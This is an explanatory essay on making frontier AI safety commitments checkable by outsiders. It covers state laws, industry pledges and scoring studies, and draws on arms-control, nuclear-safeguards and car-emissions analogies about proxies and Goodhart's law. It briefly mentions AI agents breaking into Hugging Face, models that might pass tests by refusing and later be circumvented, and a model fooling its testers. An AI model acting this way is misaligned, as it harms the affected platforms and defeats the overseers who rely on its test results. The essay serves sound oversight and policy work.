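# Turning AI safety goals into obligations that outsiders can check

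## Why a promise not to build dangerous models cannot be checked directly

An AI safety obligation is a duty that a company takes on or a government imposes to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm. Such duties have multiplied since 2023. Developers have published safety policies, governments have collected signed pledges, the European Union has a code of practice, and three American states have passed laws. Most of these duties concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The three state laws define a frontier model as a broadly usable model whose training took more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

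Most people want AI companies not to build or release dangerous models. A company could sign a promise to that effect tomorrow, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it was keeping the promise.

### No agreed measure of danger

Developers draw the line for what counts as a dangerous model in different places. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for risky abilities, compares the policies of twelve developers. On biological weapons, OpenAI put its "High" line at "meaningful" help to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and named no comparison year. Google DeepMind looked for additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Three honest evaluators who each applied one of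 these policies to the same model could therefore disagree about whether it had crossed the line.

The policies also differed in the dangers they covered. Google DeepMind's included harmful manipulation, Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Cohere's focused on risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

Legislators have had to set numerical thresholds for harm, and those thresholds have changed. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a summary of the state's AI safety law as agreed in December 2025, gives the threshold for "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least a billion dollars in damage. The final text of March 2026 lowered the number of people to more than 50, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York made the change to bring its definitions closer to California's,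 not because AI models had become more dangerous.

Even when laws set a specific number of casualties, it is hard to check whether a model crosses the line, because the number applies to a risk. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model "will materially contribute" to harm on that scale in a single incident. Applying this definition to a particular model requires a forecast, and careful people make different forecasts.

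Industry has used this difficulty to argue against outside checks. When Illinois legislators debated compulsory audits, TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the state would force private actors into "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). TechNet had an interest in the outcome, but its complaint would be fair if auditors had to decide whether a model was dangerous. Under the engrossed bill, they only had to report whether the developer had substantially complied with the act's written requirements, which still takes judgement, but far less.

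### Evidence that stays inside the company

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure a model's danger, an outsider would still need information from the developer's servers and staff to apply that measure.

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but the company can train one and use it in its own work for months without telling anybody. WTOP News mentions that Anthropic said its Mythos model was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. Outsiders knew of the problem because Anthropic told them. Had it kept quiet, they could not have told it apart from a company that had never trained such a model. The case also shows how easily a promise not to build a dangerous model can be confused with a promise not to release one, since Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public but had already built it.

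A model's test score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the most it can do. A low score can mean that the model is harmless or that the testers did not try hard enough, and an outsider who sees only the score cannot tell which. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared included a commitment on elicitation.

Outsiders also have trouble finding out what a company's staff knew. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two months later, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns well before the attack (cited in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The public learned of those warnings only because reporters saw internal company emails. At about the same time, President Trump, who prefers that the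 companies police themselves, told reporters that it is very hard for somebody to come in from outside and "get into these models".

Some of the secrecy is legitimate, because even a company that wanted to prove its good faith could not responsibly publish everything. A full account of how a model helped testers work with a pathogen would be dangerous, and a detailed description of a company's defences would help thieves. The engrossed Illinois bill therefore lets developers black out passages that would endanger public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets.

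### A promise about the future

When a company signs a promise not to build dangerous models, an inspector has nothing to check yet. Later, an inspector could find at most that the company has kept its word so far, which is weak evidence about what it will decide next year under more commercial pressure. Companies also reserve the right to revise these promises. Of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development, but all twelve allowed for revision.

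Waiting for harm is not a reliable check either. Suppose ten developers each release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Most people would call those models dangerous, so all ten developers have broken the promise, but there is about a 90 percent chance (0.99^10) that no catastrophe happens to reveal it. If one does happen, it reveals the violation too late for the promise to prevent the harm.

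### Goals, proxies and verifiers

Drafters get around this by writing the obligation about something outsiders can observe. The safety goal is the outcome they want, for example that no developer releases a model able to cause a catastrophe. The proxy is the fact they put in its place, for example that the developer published its test results before the release. The verifier is whoever judges whether the developer met the obligation, such as a regulator, an auditor, an evaluator, a rival company or the public.

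New York's legislation is a fairly clear example of replacing a safety goal with duties that outsiders can check. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists the final law's main requirements as reports, a published framework, registration and incident notices, and the list includes no such ban. The state's attorney general can sue large developers for failing to submit required reports or for making false statements, according to the Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. A court can decide whether a developer submitted a report without deciding whether its model is dangerous.

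A developer can meet a proxy obligation and still defeat its goal, for example by publishing honest results from weak tests and then releasing a dangerous model. A developer can also breach one without putting anyone at risk, for example by missing a filing date for a model that would never have hurt anyone.

Obligations of this sort come in three kinds, and the engrossed Illinois bill has all of them. A process obligation is a duty to follow a stated procedure, such as the bill's requirement that large developers review their safety policy at least once a year. A disclosure obligation is a duty to tell the public or an authority certain things by a certain time. Under the bill, developers must publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. An access obligation is a duty to let an outsider examine models, records, systems or staff. The bill requires the developer to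 give its auditor all the materials the audit reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published.

Process obligations are the hardest to verify on their own, because reviews happen in private and the public sees at most the resulting document. Drafters therefore tend to pair a procedure with a duty to publish or to give an auditor access, as the Illinois legislators did.

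The same terms for documents and people recur in nearly every law and pledge. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It applies to the company and changes every year or so. A system card covers one model or a family of models and describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Legislators usually call their version a transparency report, and under the engrossed Illinois bill a system card with the required contents counts as one.

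Outside evaluators such as METR test the models themselves, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute do similar work. New York has founded a centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems and help the state review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An auditor in the Illinois sense instead checks whether the company did what its policy or the law required.

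These arrangements need groundwork that drafters often leave out. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* critiqued a blueprint for federal rules, concluding that the obligations it presents as a list must be met in sequence and have unstated prerequisites. The criticism covered severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, which are among the blueprint's most important requirements.

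### The main pledges and laws

The White House commitments of July 2023 are the oldest of the instruments still in use. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made them after talks with the Biden administration, and eight more joined that September. The commitments have no legal force and, by their own terms, last until regulation on the same matters takes effect.

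In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The commitments are voluntary, but anyone can check whether a company has kept the central promise, which is to publish a safety framework. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks.

The European Commission published the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign it, and Meta refused. But the EU's AI Act imposes the underlying duties on every provider of general-purpose models on the European market, whether or not it signs. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The Commission can fine model providers under the Act from August 2026.

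California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American statute aimed at frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers everyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the act as converting voluntary corporate commitments into enforceable duties, and adds that much of it codifies what the big companies already claimed to do.

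New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and the final, amended text on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has opened its registration portal for large developers, and on 17 November 2026 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law.

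Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It also uses California's thresholds, and it is the first American law to require an independent audit every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers do not begin until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

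Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (later official accounts list SpaceX in xAI's place). It is a single page of voluntary promises about internal controls and audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. At a meeting on 3 December 2026, the companies set dates for carrying it out. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to aim for a first board-level review of their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

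No federal statute overrides the three state laws. The administration has tried for a year to override state AI rules, but only through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress may still settle the matter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act. At the start of December, its Democratic co-author was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the change.

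## The parts of a checkable obligation

Every kind of obligation that outsiders can check has nine parts. The drafter has to decide whom it binds, which models it covers, what event triggers it, what act it requires, when the act is due, what evidence the act leaves, who verifies it, what exceptions it allows and what happens after a breach.

Take the goal "do not release a model that gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon". It names a forbidden act, the release, and leaves almost everything else open. A drafter might turn it into something like this made-up clause, whose numbers are only illustrations:

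> A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and has annual revenue above $500 million, must run a trial on each new model above that size. The trial compares novices who use the model with novices who use only the internet, on a fixed set of biology tasks. The company must file the results with the national AI institute at least 30 days before anyone outside the company can use the model, and must keep the tested version, the transcripts and the scores for five years. It may not release the model if the average score of the novices who used it is more than 1.5 times that of the novices who used only the internet. The institute may rerun the trial, and may exempt access for biodefence laboratories it has approved. A company that files late, or releases a model that exceeds the 1.5 limit, must pay up to $1 million and withdraw the model.

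### The bioweapon clause, part by part

The original goal applies to everyone, so an inspector would not know where to start. The clause uses the two thresholds from the state laws, so a regulator can draw up a list of companies, as New York is doing through registration. Training compute is harder for outsiders to confirm than a name on a register. The thresholds also leave out a start-up with a small, specialised biology model, and anyone who downloads a free model and removes its safeguards.

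Which models an obligation covers matters as much as which companies it covers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe how the White House changed which models its 2023 pledge covered within two months. The July text covered models more powerful than the current industry frontier, so a company that trailed the leaders could have kept releasing models that the pledge didn't cover. The September text covered models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. Both versions require a judgement about which model is "more powerful", whereas the made-up clause needs only a number. But the clause doesn't cover an old model that becomes more dangerous when the company connects it to new tools, because there is no new model to test.

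Companies often release a model to selected customers before the public gets it, so the bioweapon clause starts from the first use by any outsider. American and Russian negotiators faced a similar choice with missiles when they wrote New START (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*) in 2010. A long-range missile came under the treaty when it first left its factory, and a silo launcher when the silo door was first in place and closed. A satellite has some chance of observing either event. The bioweapon clause has no such trigger for the months when a company uses a model only internally, although a thief could steal it then.

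A trigger can also be a warning sign or what rivals do. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks company commitments, suggests that a company could promise to take a costly measure if it is assured that all other leading developers will too. More companies might sign such a promise, but someone then has to check whether the condition was met as well as whether the company acted.

The required act is the part of the clause that differs most from the goal. An evaluator can't observe "serious help" directly but can compare two average scores. The White House commitments use a softer act for the same danger. Companies promised that their testing would give "significant attention" to the ways AI systems can lower barriers to making weapons, and attention is very hard to measure.

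The trial measures danger imperfectly. Its tasks have to be harmless stand-ins, because no responsible company would have volunteers grow a dangerous pathogen. A model that greatly helps trained microbiologists but confuses novices would pass. A model that refused most biology questions during the trial might also pass, even if attackers later found a way around the refusals. Chance affects the result too. If a model's true effect were exactly 1.5, roughly half of all trials would put it below that line.

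Deleting the sentence that forbids release would make the clause even easier to check, and companies would object less. But the clause would then require companies only to test and file, much as New York replaced its ban on risky releases with duties to report.

Anyone can tell if the company misses the deadline. The 30 days also give the institute time to act before the release, which a duty to publish on release day would not. But the company may continue training the model after the trial, so the clause requires it to keep the tested version for the institute to compare with the released one. The institute can use the transcripts and scores to redo the calculation, though a company that ran three trials could still file only the one with the mildest results. Requiring companies to register each trial before it starts would largely prevent this.

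The clause sends the transcripts to an institute because publishing them could be dangerous, so the public has to rely on the institute's competence and independence. Lowenthal's *The START Proposal* (1982), a report for the US Congress on nuclear arms talks, separates monitoring (collecting data) from verification (judging what the data mean and how to respond). The public can do neither under this clause. The report adds that specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a certainty nobody could reach. Instead, they asked whether verification was adequate and rated their confidence on a scale from very low to high.

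Exceptions can undo the obligation if the company grants them to itself. Here the institute approves each laboratory, which leaves a list that somebody can inspect. The penalty is less convincing. The $1 million fine, which matches California's maximum, is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough for the clause to cover. Withdrawal works when the model runs on the company's own servers, but does little once people have downloaded it.

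### What the Seoul text pins down

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains both checkable and uncheckable promises. The companies it lists promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025. Outsiders can check this promise because it has named companies, a specific act, a deadline and a document that anyone can look for. The same companies also promised to "continually invest in advancing their ability" to carry out the other commitments. That promise has no amount, date or record, so it is hard to imagine evidence that would show a company had broken it.

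The promise closest to the safety goal falls between the two. Companies agreed not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But the companies set those thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". A footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but names no assessor. An outsider can check that a framework contains thresholds, but very little about whether the company respects them.

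Other clauses are precise about the wrong thing. Companies must explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. Companies must also be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal more commercial information than the benefit to society justifies. The company makes that judgment itself, although it is still supposed to share more detail with trusted bodies such as its home government.

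Even the duty to publish a framework leaves out most of the goal, because a company could meet it with a short document whose thresholds no model would ever reach. Still, publication gives critics a text to compare with the company's later conduct, which the promise to invest does not.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues wrote down what would count as keeping each of the 2023 White House commitments, which the drafters had not done. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text, and scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently made all 480 scoring decisions and agreed on 363 of them, or about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They name the ambiguity of the commitments as a core source of the disagreements, so the agreement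 rate is also a rough measure of how checkable the wording was.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13 percent.

Companies scored highest on the commitment to watermarking, meaning marks or records that identify AI-made audio and images, with an average of 92 percent. Half of them made no audio or image models and received full marks automatically. The other eight averaged 84 percent, still higher than the score on any other commitment. The watermarking commitment failed on the first part of an obligation, because the White House had bound companies to a promise that could not apply to them.

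Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. The paper gives the average score as 17 percent in its abstract and 23 percent in its results, and either figure would rank last. They differ because the paper lists one company, Palantir, among those that scored zero but gives it full marks in the table of scores.

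The indicators on sharing information show how much it matters which act an obligation requires. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. They would all have met an obligation that required only membership. Only seven earned the point for joining a forum that shares information about risks, and only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, for sharing information with the government.

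Wang and colleagues scored only what companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Yet only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged the companies to publish anything. A zero for protecting model weights could therefore mean poor security, or good security that the company sensibly kept private.

The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. So the 53 percent is best read as the share of promises for which companies had published acceptable proof, which may be higher or lower than the share they kept.

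To fill in the missing parts, the paper recommends that drafters state what evidence is enough, fit each promise to the company's role in the industry, and require signatories to report on what they have done, for example after six months.

### Counting launchers because nobody could count warheads

Nuclear negotiators had faced a similar problem decades earlier. Although they most wanted to limit warheads, a satellite can see a closed silo but not how many warheads are on the missile inside. The first Soviet-American agreement on strategic arms, SALT I of 1972, therefore limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes. Lowenthal attributes this choice partly to what each side could monitor.

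The agreement allowed the United States 1,054 land-based long-range missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, and put no limit on warheads. Either side could put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target, without raising its missile count. "Launchers don't kill," Edward Rowny, an American general who negotiated the follow-up treaty, SALT II, and was a critic of it, complained in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He thought the Soviets were getting around the intent of the agreement by producing more warheads.

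The SALT II negotiators found a better proxy. Each side could watch the other's test flights and count the warheads that a missile released, so they counted every missile of a type as carrying the largest number that type had carried in a test. This closed the loophole but overcounted some missiles. The American Minuteman III had flown with seven warheads, though the United States said that it deployed the missile with only three. Lowenthal worked out that 550 of these missiles would count as 3,850 warheads under a strict version of the rule, though only 1,650 were actually in place. He also saw a perverse incentive to load all seven warheads, since each missile would count as seven whatever it carried.

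Under New START, the United States and Russia could use a more accurate proxy, the actual number of warheads on each missile, because they agreed to let inspectors in. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base, pick a missile at short notice and count its warheads under covers that hid their design, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

The negotiators instead counted each bomber as a single warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20. Neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. A country with 50 bombers able to carry 16 weapons each could have put 800 weapons on them and declared 50.

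The rule also changed the two sides' incentives. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) pointed out that under the previous treaty, the United States counted weapons stored at bomber bases, and it moved many of them to central storage. With a flat count of one, the number of bombs at a base no longer affected the total. *The "New START" Agreement*, a hostile commentary from New Paradigms Forum, concluded that the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all. But the rule was easy to apply, and the treaty still capped the number of bombers.

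The treaty also let either country leave on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Russia did not use this exit clause, but it suspended the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

### Turning "no diversion" into kilograms and weeks

Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to turn their civilian nuclear material into bombs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot see a country's intentions, so the agency's rules set the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because of the phrase "for purposes unknown", inspectors don't have to prove a motive if material is missing and nobody can explain where it went. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*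 (Cochran, 2005) quotes the objective and explains how an advisory group proposed numbers for it in 1977.

The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". How quickly inspectors aim to detect a diversion depends on how long a country would need to turn each type of material into metal bomb parts, if it had everything else ready.

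| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

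Inspectors can use these numbers. At each site, the agency tries to establish that no significant quantity has gone missing between stocktakings, and that nobody has taken that much at once during the year. An earlier edition of the glossary, which Cochran quotes, also gave standard detection times of one month for unused weapon-grade material, three months for material in used fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium.

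Cochran thinks the numbers are too lenient. He estimates that the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. He also points out that a one-month detection goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days a country would need to shape metal it already had, so the agency could meet its goal and still find out too late. He adds that inspections were less frequent than even these goals implied.

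The US Department of Energy uses a plutonium threshold of 4 kg, while the IAEA uses 8 kg, according to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, at member states' expense. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded and any change as politically charged. The threshold therefore depends on what governments will spend on inspections as well as on physics.

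For years, inspectors applied these numbers mainly at sites that governments had declared. Then the agency discovered undeclared material and activities in some countries with full safeguards agreements. In 1993 it began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to a model agreement giving it wider legal authority. The bioweapon clause has the same weakness as the early inspections, since the institute would test only the models that companies told it about.

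## How to measure what an obligation keeps of the goal

A country could account for every kilogram of nuclear material at its declared sites and still hide more elsewhere. An obligation can fall short of its goal through missed violations, as in this case, and through false alarms, lateness and drift. American meat inspection provides examples of the first three.

A missed violation happens when somebody meets the obligation but violates the goal. The miss rate is the share of goal violations that are missed. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how federal inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to detect microbes. If inspectors passed 70 of 100 contaminated carcasses, the miss rate would be 70 percent.

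A false alarm is a breach that does no damage to the goal. For example, American meat plants have had to analyse the hazards in their own processes since the late 1990s. A plant that omits a hazard from its analysis but sells clean meat is still in breach.

Lateness means that people discover a breach only after the harm. For example, a laboratory can find bacteria that an inspector can't smell, but plants sometimes have to ship perishable meat before the results come back. People may then eat the meat before even a perfectly accurate test can protect them.

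Drift means that the proxy tracks the goal less well once people aim at the proxy. After the European Union limited the carbon dioxide that new cars could emit in a laboratory test, their emissions fell much faster in the laboratory than on the road.

### What outsiders learn from compliance

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models violate the safety goal, and that 95 percent of the good models and 70 percent of the bad ones meet some obligation. Then 855 good models and 70 bad ones meet it. An outsider who knows only that a model met the obligation should put the chance that it is bad at 70 in 925, or about 7.6 percent. Before the check it was 10 percent, so the outsider has learned very little. If the miss rate were 20 percent instead of 70, only 20 bad models would meet the obligation, and the chance would fall to about 2.3 percent.

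These numbers are made up. To measure a real miss rate, researchers would need another way to identify which models violate the goal, which is hard when developers disagree about what counts as dangerous. Wang and colleagues' 53 percent average for the White House commitments is not a miss rate, because a company could score 100 percent and still release a dangerous model.

The value of a check depends on how differently good and bad models fare on it. In the example, the odds that a model is bad start at 1 to 9. When a model complies, an outsider multiplies those odds by the miss rate (the share of bad models that comply) divided by the share of good models that comply, here 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. If every company meets an obligation, the multiplier is 1 and outsiders learn nothing. Giving companies credit for joining a government consortium had this problem, because all 16 companies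 belonged to it.

A breach is evidence too that a model is bad, but weaker evidence than it seems. In the first example, 75 models breach the obligation, and 45 of them are good. The share of false alarms rises when bad models are rarer. If only 10 in 1,000 were bad and the miss rate were 20 percent, about 50 good models and 8 bad ones would breach the obligation. A regulator who blocked every model in breach would be wrong about six times out of seven, so a closer look is often a better first response than a ban.

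When the goal is prevention, a bad model caught only after release counts as a miss. If an obligation catches 80 of 100 bad models, but 40 of those only after release, then 60 of the 100 reach the public undetected, and the miss rate is 60% rather than 20%.

### Combining two checks

Drafters can reduce missed violations by requiring two checks, such as one by the developer and one by a government institute. If each check misses 30 percent of bad models and their failures are independent, only 9 percent get past both (0.3 × 0.3). But if the checks fail on the same models, 30 percent still get past both.

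The table applies this to the same 1,000 models and assumes that each check wrongly fails 5 percent of the good ones.

| Obligation | Bad models that meet it (of 100) | Good models that meet it (of 900) | Chance that a complying model is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One check, 70% miss rate | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| One check, 20% miss rate | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Two independent checks, 30% each | 9 | 812 | 1.1% |
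| Two checks that fail on the same models, 30% each | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |

Real pairs of checks usually fall between the last two rows. Two teams that ask a model similar questions will probably miss the same hidden ability, and a clean result from both may mean only that neither tried hard enough. A test and a protected channel for staff complaints are less likely to fail together, because engineers can still report concerns about a model that has fooled its testers.

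The best check to add to an existing one is whichever catches the most bad models that the existing one misses, even if it is mediocre overall. Two checks that each miss 30 percent of bad models would together catch them all if they missed different ones. But adding checks also makes more good models fail. If 5 percent of good models fail a single check, nearly 10 percent will fail at least one of two independent checks.

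### Drift in European car emissions

To measure drift, researchers need data on both the proxy and the goal over many years. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, has collected such data for European cars. In 2009, the EU first set mandatory limits on new cars' average CO2 emissions, as measured in a laboratory test in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The council compared the test results with fuel use on the road, as recorded by fuel-tracking websites, company fleets and motoring magazines.

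*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) uses data on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. New cars in 2001 emitted about 8 percent more CO2 on the road than in the laboratory. By 2017 the gap was 39 percent. The official average fell by 30 percent over the same years, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, and manufacturers met their 2015 target two years early. The estimated fall on the road was only 10 percent, from 182 to 163 grams. Many of the records came from volunteers, who may not drive like everyone else, but the gap widened in all 15 data sources.

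According to the studies that Tietge and colleagues reviewed, most of the growth came from manufacturers tuning cars to the test and using loopholes in the procedure, rather than from changes in how people drive. For example, the test rollers have to reproduce the air and rolling resistance of a real road, and manufacturers submitted lower resistance values than independent organisations measured. One study attributed more than a third of the gap to these values. Another attributed more than half of it to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory test. The gap also tended to jump when a manufacturer launched a new generation of a model.

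Some of the drift had more innocent causes. Air conditioning and entertainment systems became nearly universal, and technicians switched them off during the test.

The gap stopped growing after 2015, when manufacturers had met one target and the next was several years away. Tietge and colleagues list the reduced pressure as a possible reason, along with falling sales of diesel cars, which have a larger gap. They also suggest that manufacturers may have used up the loopholes.

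From 2017 the EU phased in a more realistic test. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) found that the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions in 2018 was 7.7 percent for cars that took the new test and 32.7 percent for cars still on the old one. By 2022 the gap under the new test had reached 14.1 percent, although that figure is based on only about 2,700 cars.

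The newest figures come from fuel meters that the EU has required in new cars since 2021. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) analysed meter data from about 8 million cars. Petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids, emitted 18 percent more than their official values in 2021 and 19 percent more in 2023. Drivers' own reports put the gap at only 11 to 12 percent for those years, but it rose in both sources.

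Plug-in hybrids, which run on a charged battery or on fuel, have done far worse. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value, mainly because the official formula assumes that people drive on electricity much more than they do. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* gives a calculated average of 145 grams per kilometre for 2024 cars, against an official 24. A year earlier the figures were 138 and 28, so real emissions rose while the official value fell.

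Even so, the limits reduced emissions on the road. Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions for all new cars fell by 28 percent and estimated road emissions by 15 percent. Nearly all of the reduction on the road came from sales of fully electric cars. Among other new cars, official emissions fell by 16 percent and estimated road emissions by 1 percent.

The European Commission must by law monitor the meter data so that official values stay representative, according to the European Environment Agency. It must also assess whether to start adjusting each manufacturer's results for its road emissions in 2030, two decades after the first limits.

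Corrections meet resistance, however. The EU adjusted its formula for plug-in hybrids in 2025 and plans another change for 2027, but carmakers want the 2027 change cancelled, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections.

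Researchers could see this drift because a litre of fuel releases a known amount of CO2, so anyone with a fuel log can calculate a car's actual emissions. There is no comparable record for catastrophic risk from AI, so an AI test could drift as far from its goal as the car test did without any data to show it.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now call the general problem of proxies that fail when someone pursues them Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such failures, which call for different remedies.

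In the **regressional** case, the simplest, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so anyone who selects the highest scores also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Suppose that real safety and luck vary equally widely among AI developers and that both follow a bell curve. Developers that score 20 points above average will then be only 10 points safer than average, on average. Better measurement shrinks this gap, but any imperfect proxy leaves some of it.

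An **extremal** failure occurs when a proxy tracks the goal well in the range where people studied it but badly beyond that range. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. Similarly, a biology quiz that ranks weak AI models sensibly might be of little use for ranking much stronger ones.

In the **causal** case, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. If careful companies happened to write long safety frameworks, a law requiring long frameworks would lead every company to write one, and length would no longer distinguish the careful companies.

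In the **adversarial** form, someone with different aims exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The carmakers' resistance values are another example. The air conditioners fit less neatly, because manufacturers installed them to please buyers. Regulators could deal with the air conditioners by switching them on during the test, but for the resistance values they also need someone independent to do the measuring.

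Optimizing a proxy too hard can stop helping the goal or start to harm it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and prove that which one occurs depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. When very large errors are relatively common, optimizing the proxy further can harm the goal. By this reasoning, a test that is wildly wrong about a few models is a greater risk than one that is slightly wrong about all of them.

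### Why regulators accept process duties

A regulator that can measure an outcome can avoid much of this trouble by prescribing the outcome itself. Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by which stage of a company's work they target. A rule on outcomes might cap workers' exposure to a chemical and leave the method to the company, which works where the regulator can measure results cheaply. A rule on acts prescribes particular equipment or steps, and works where companies operate in similar ways and their technology is stable.

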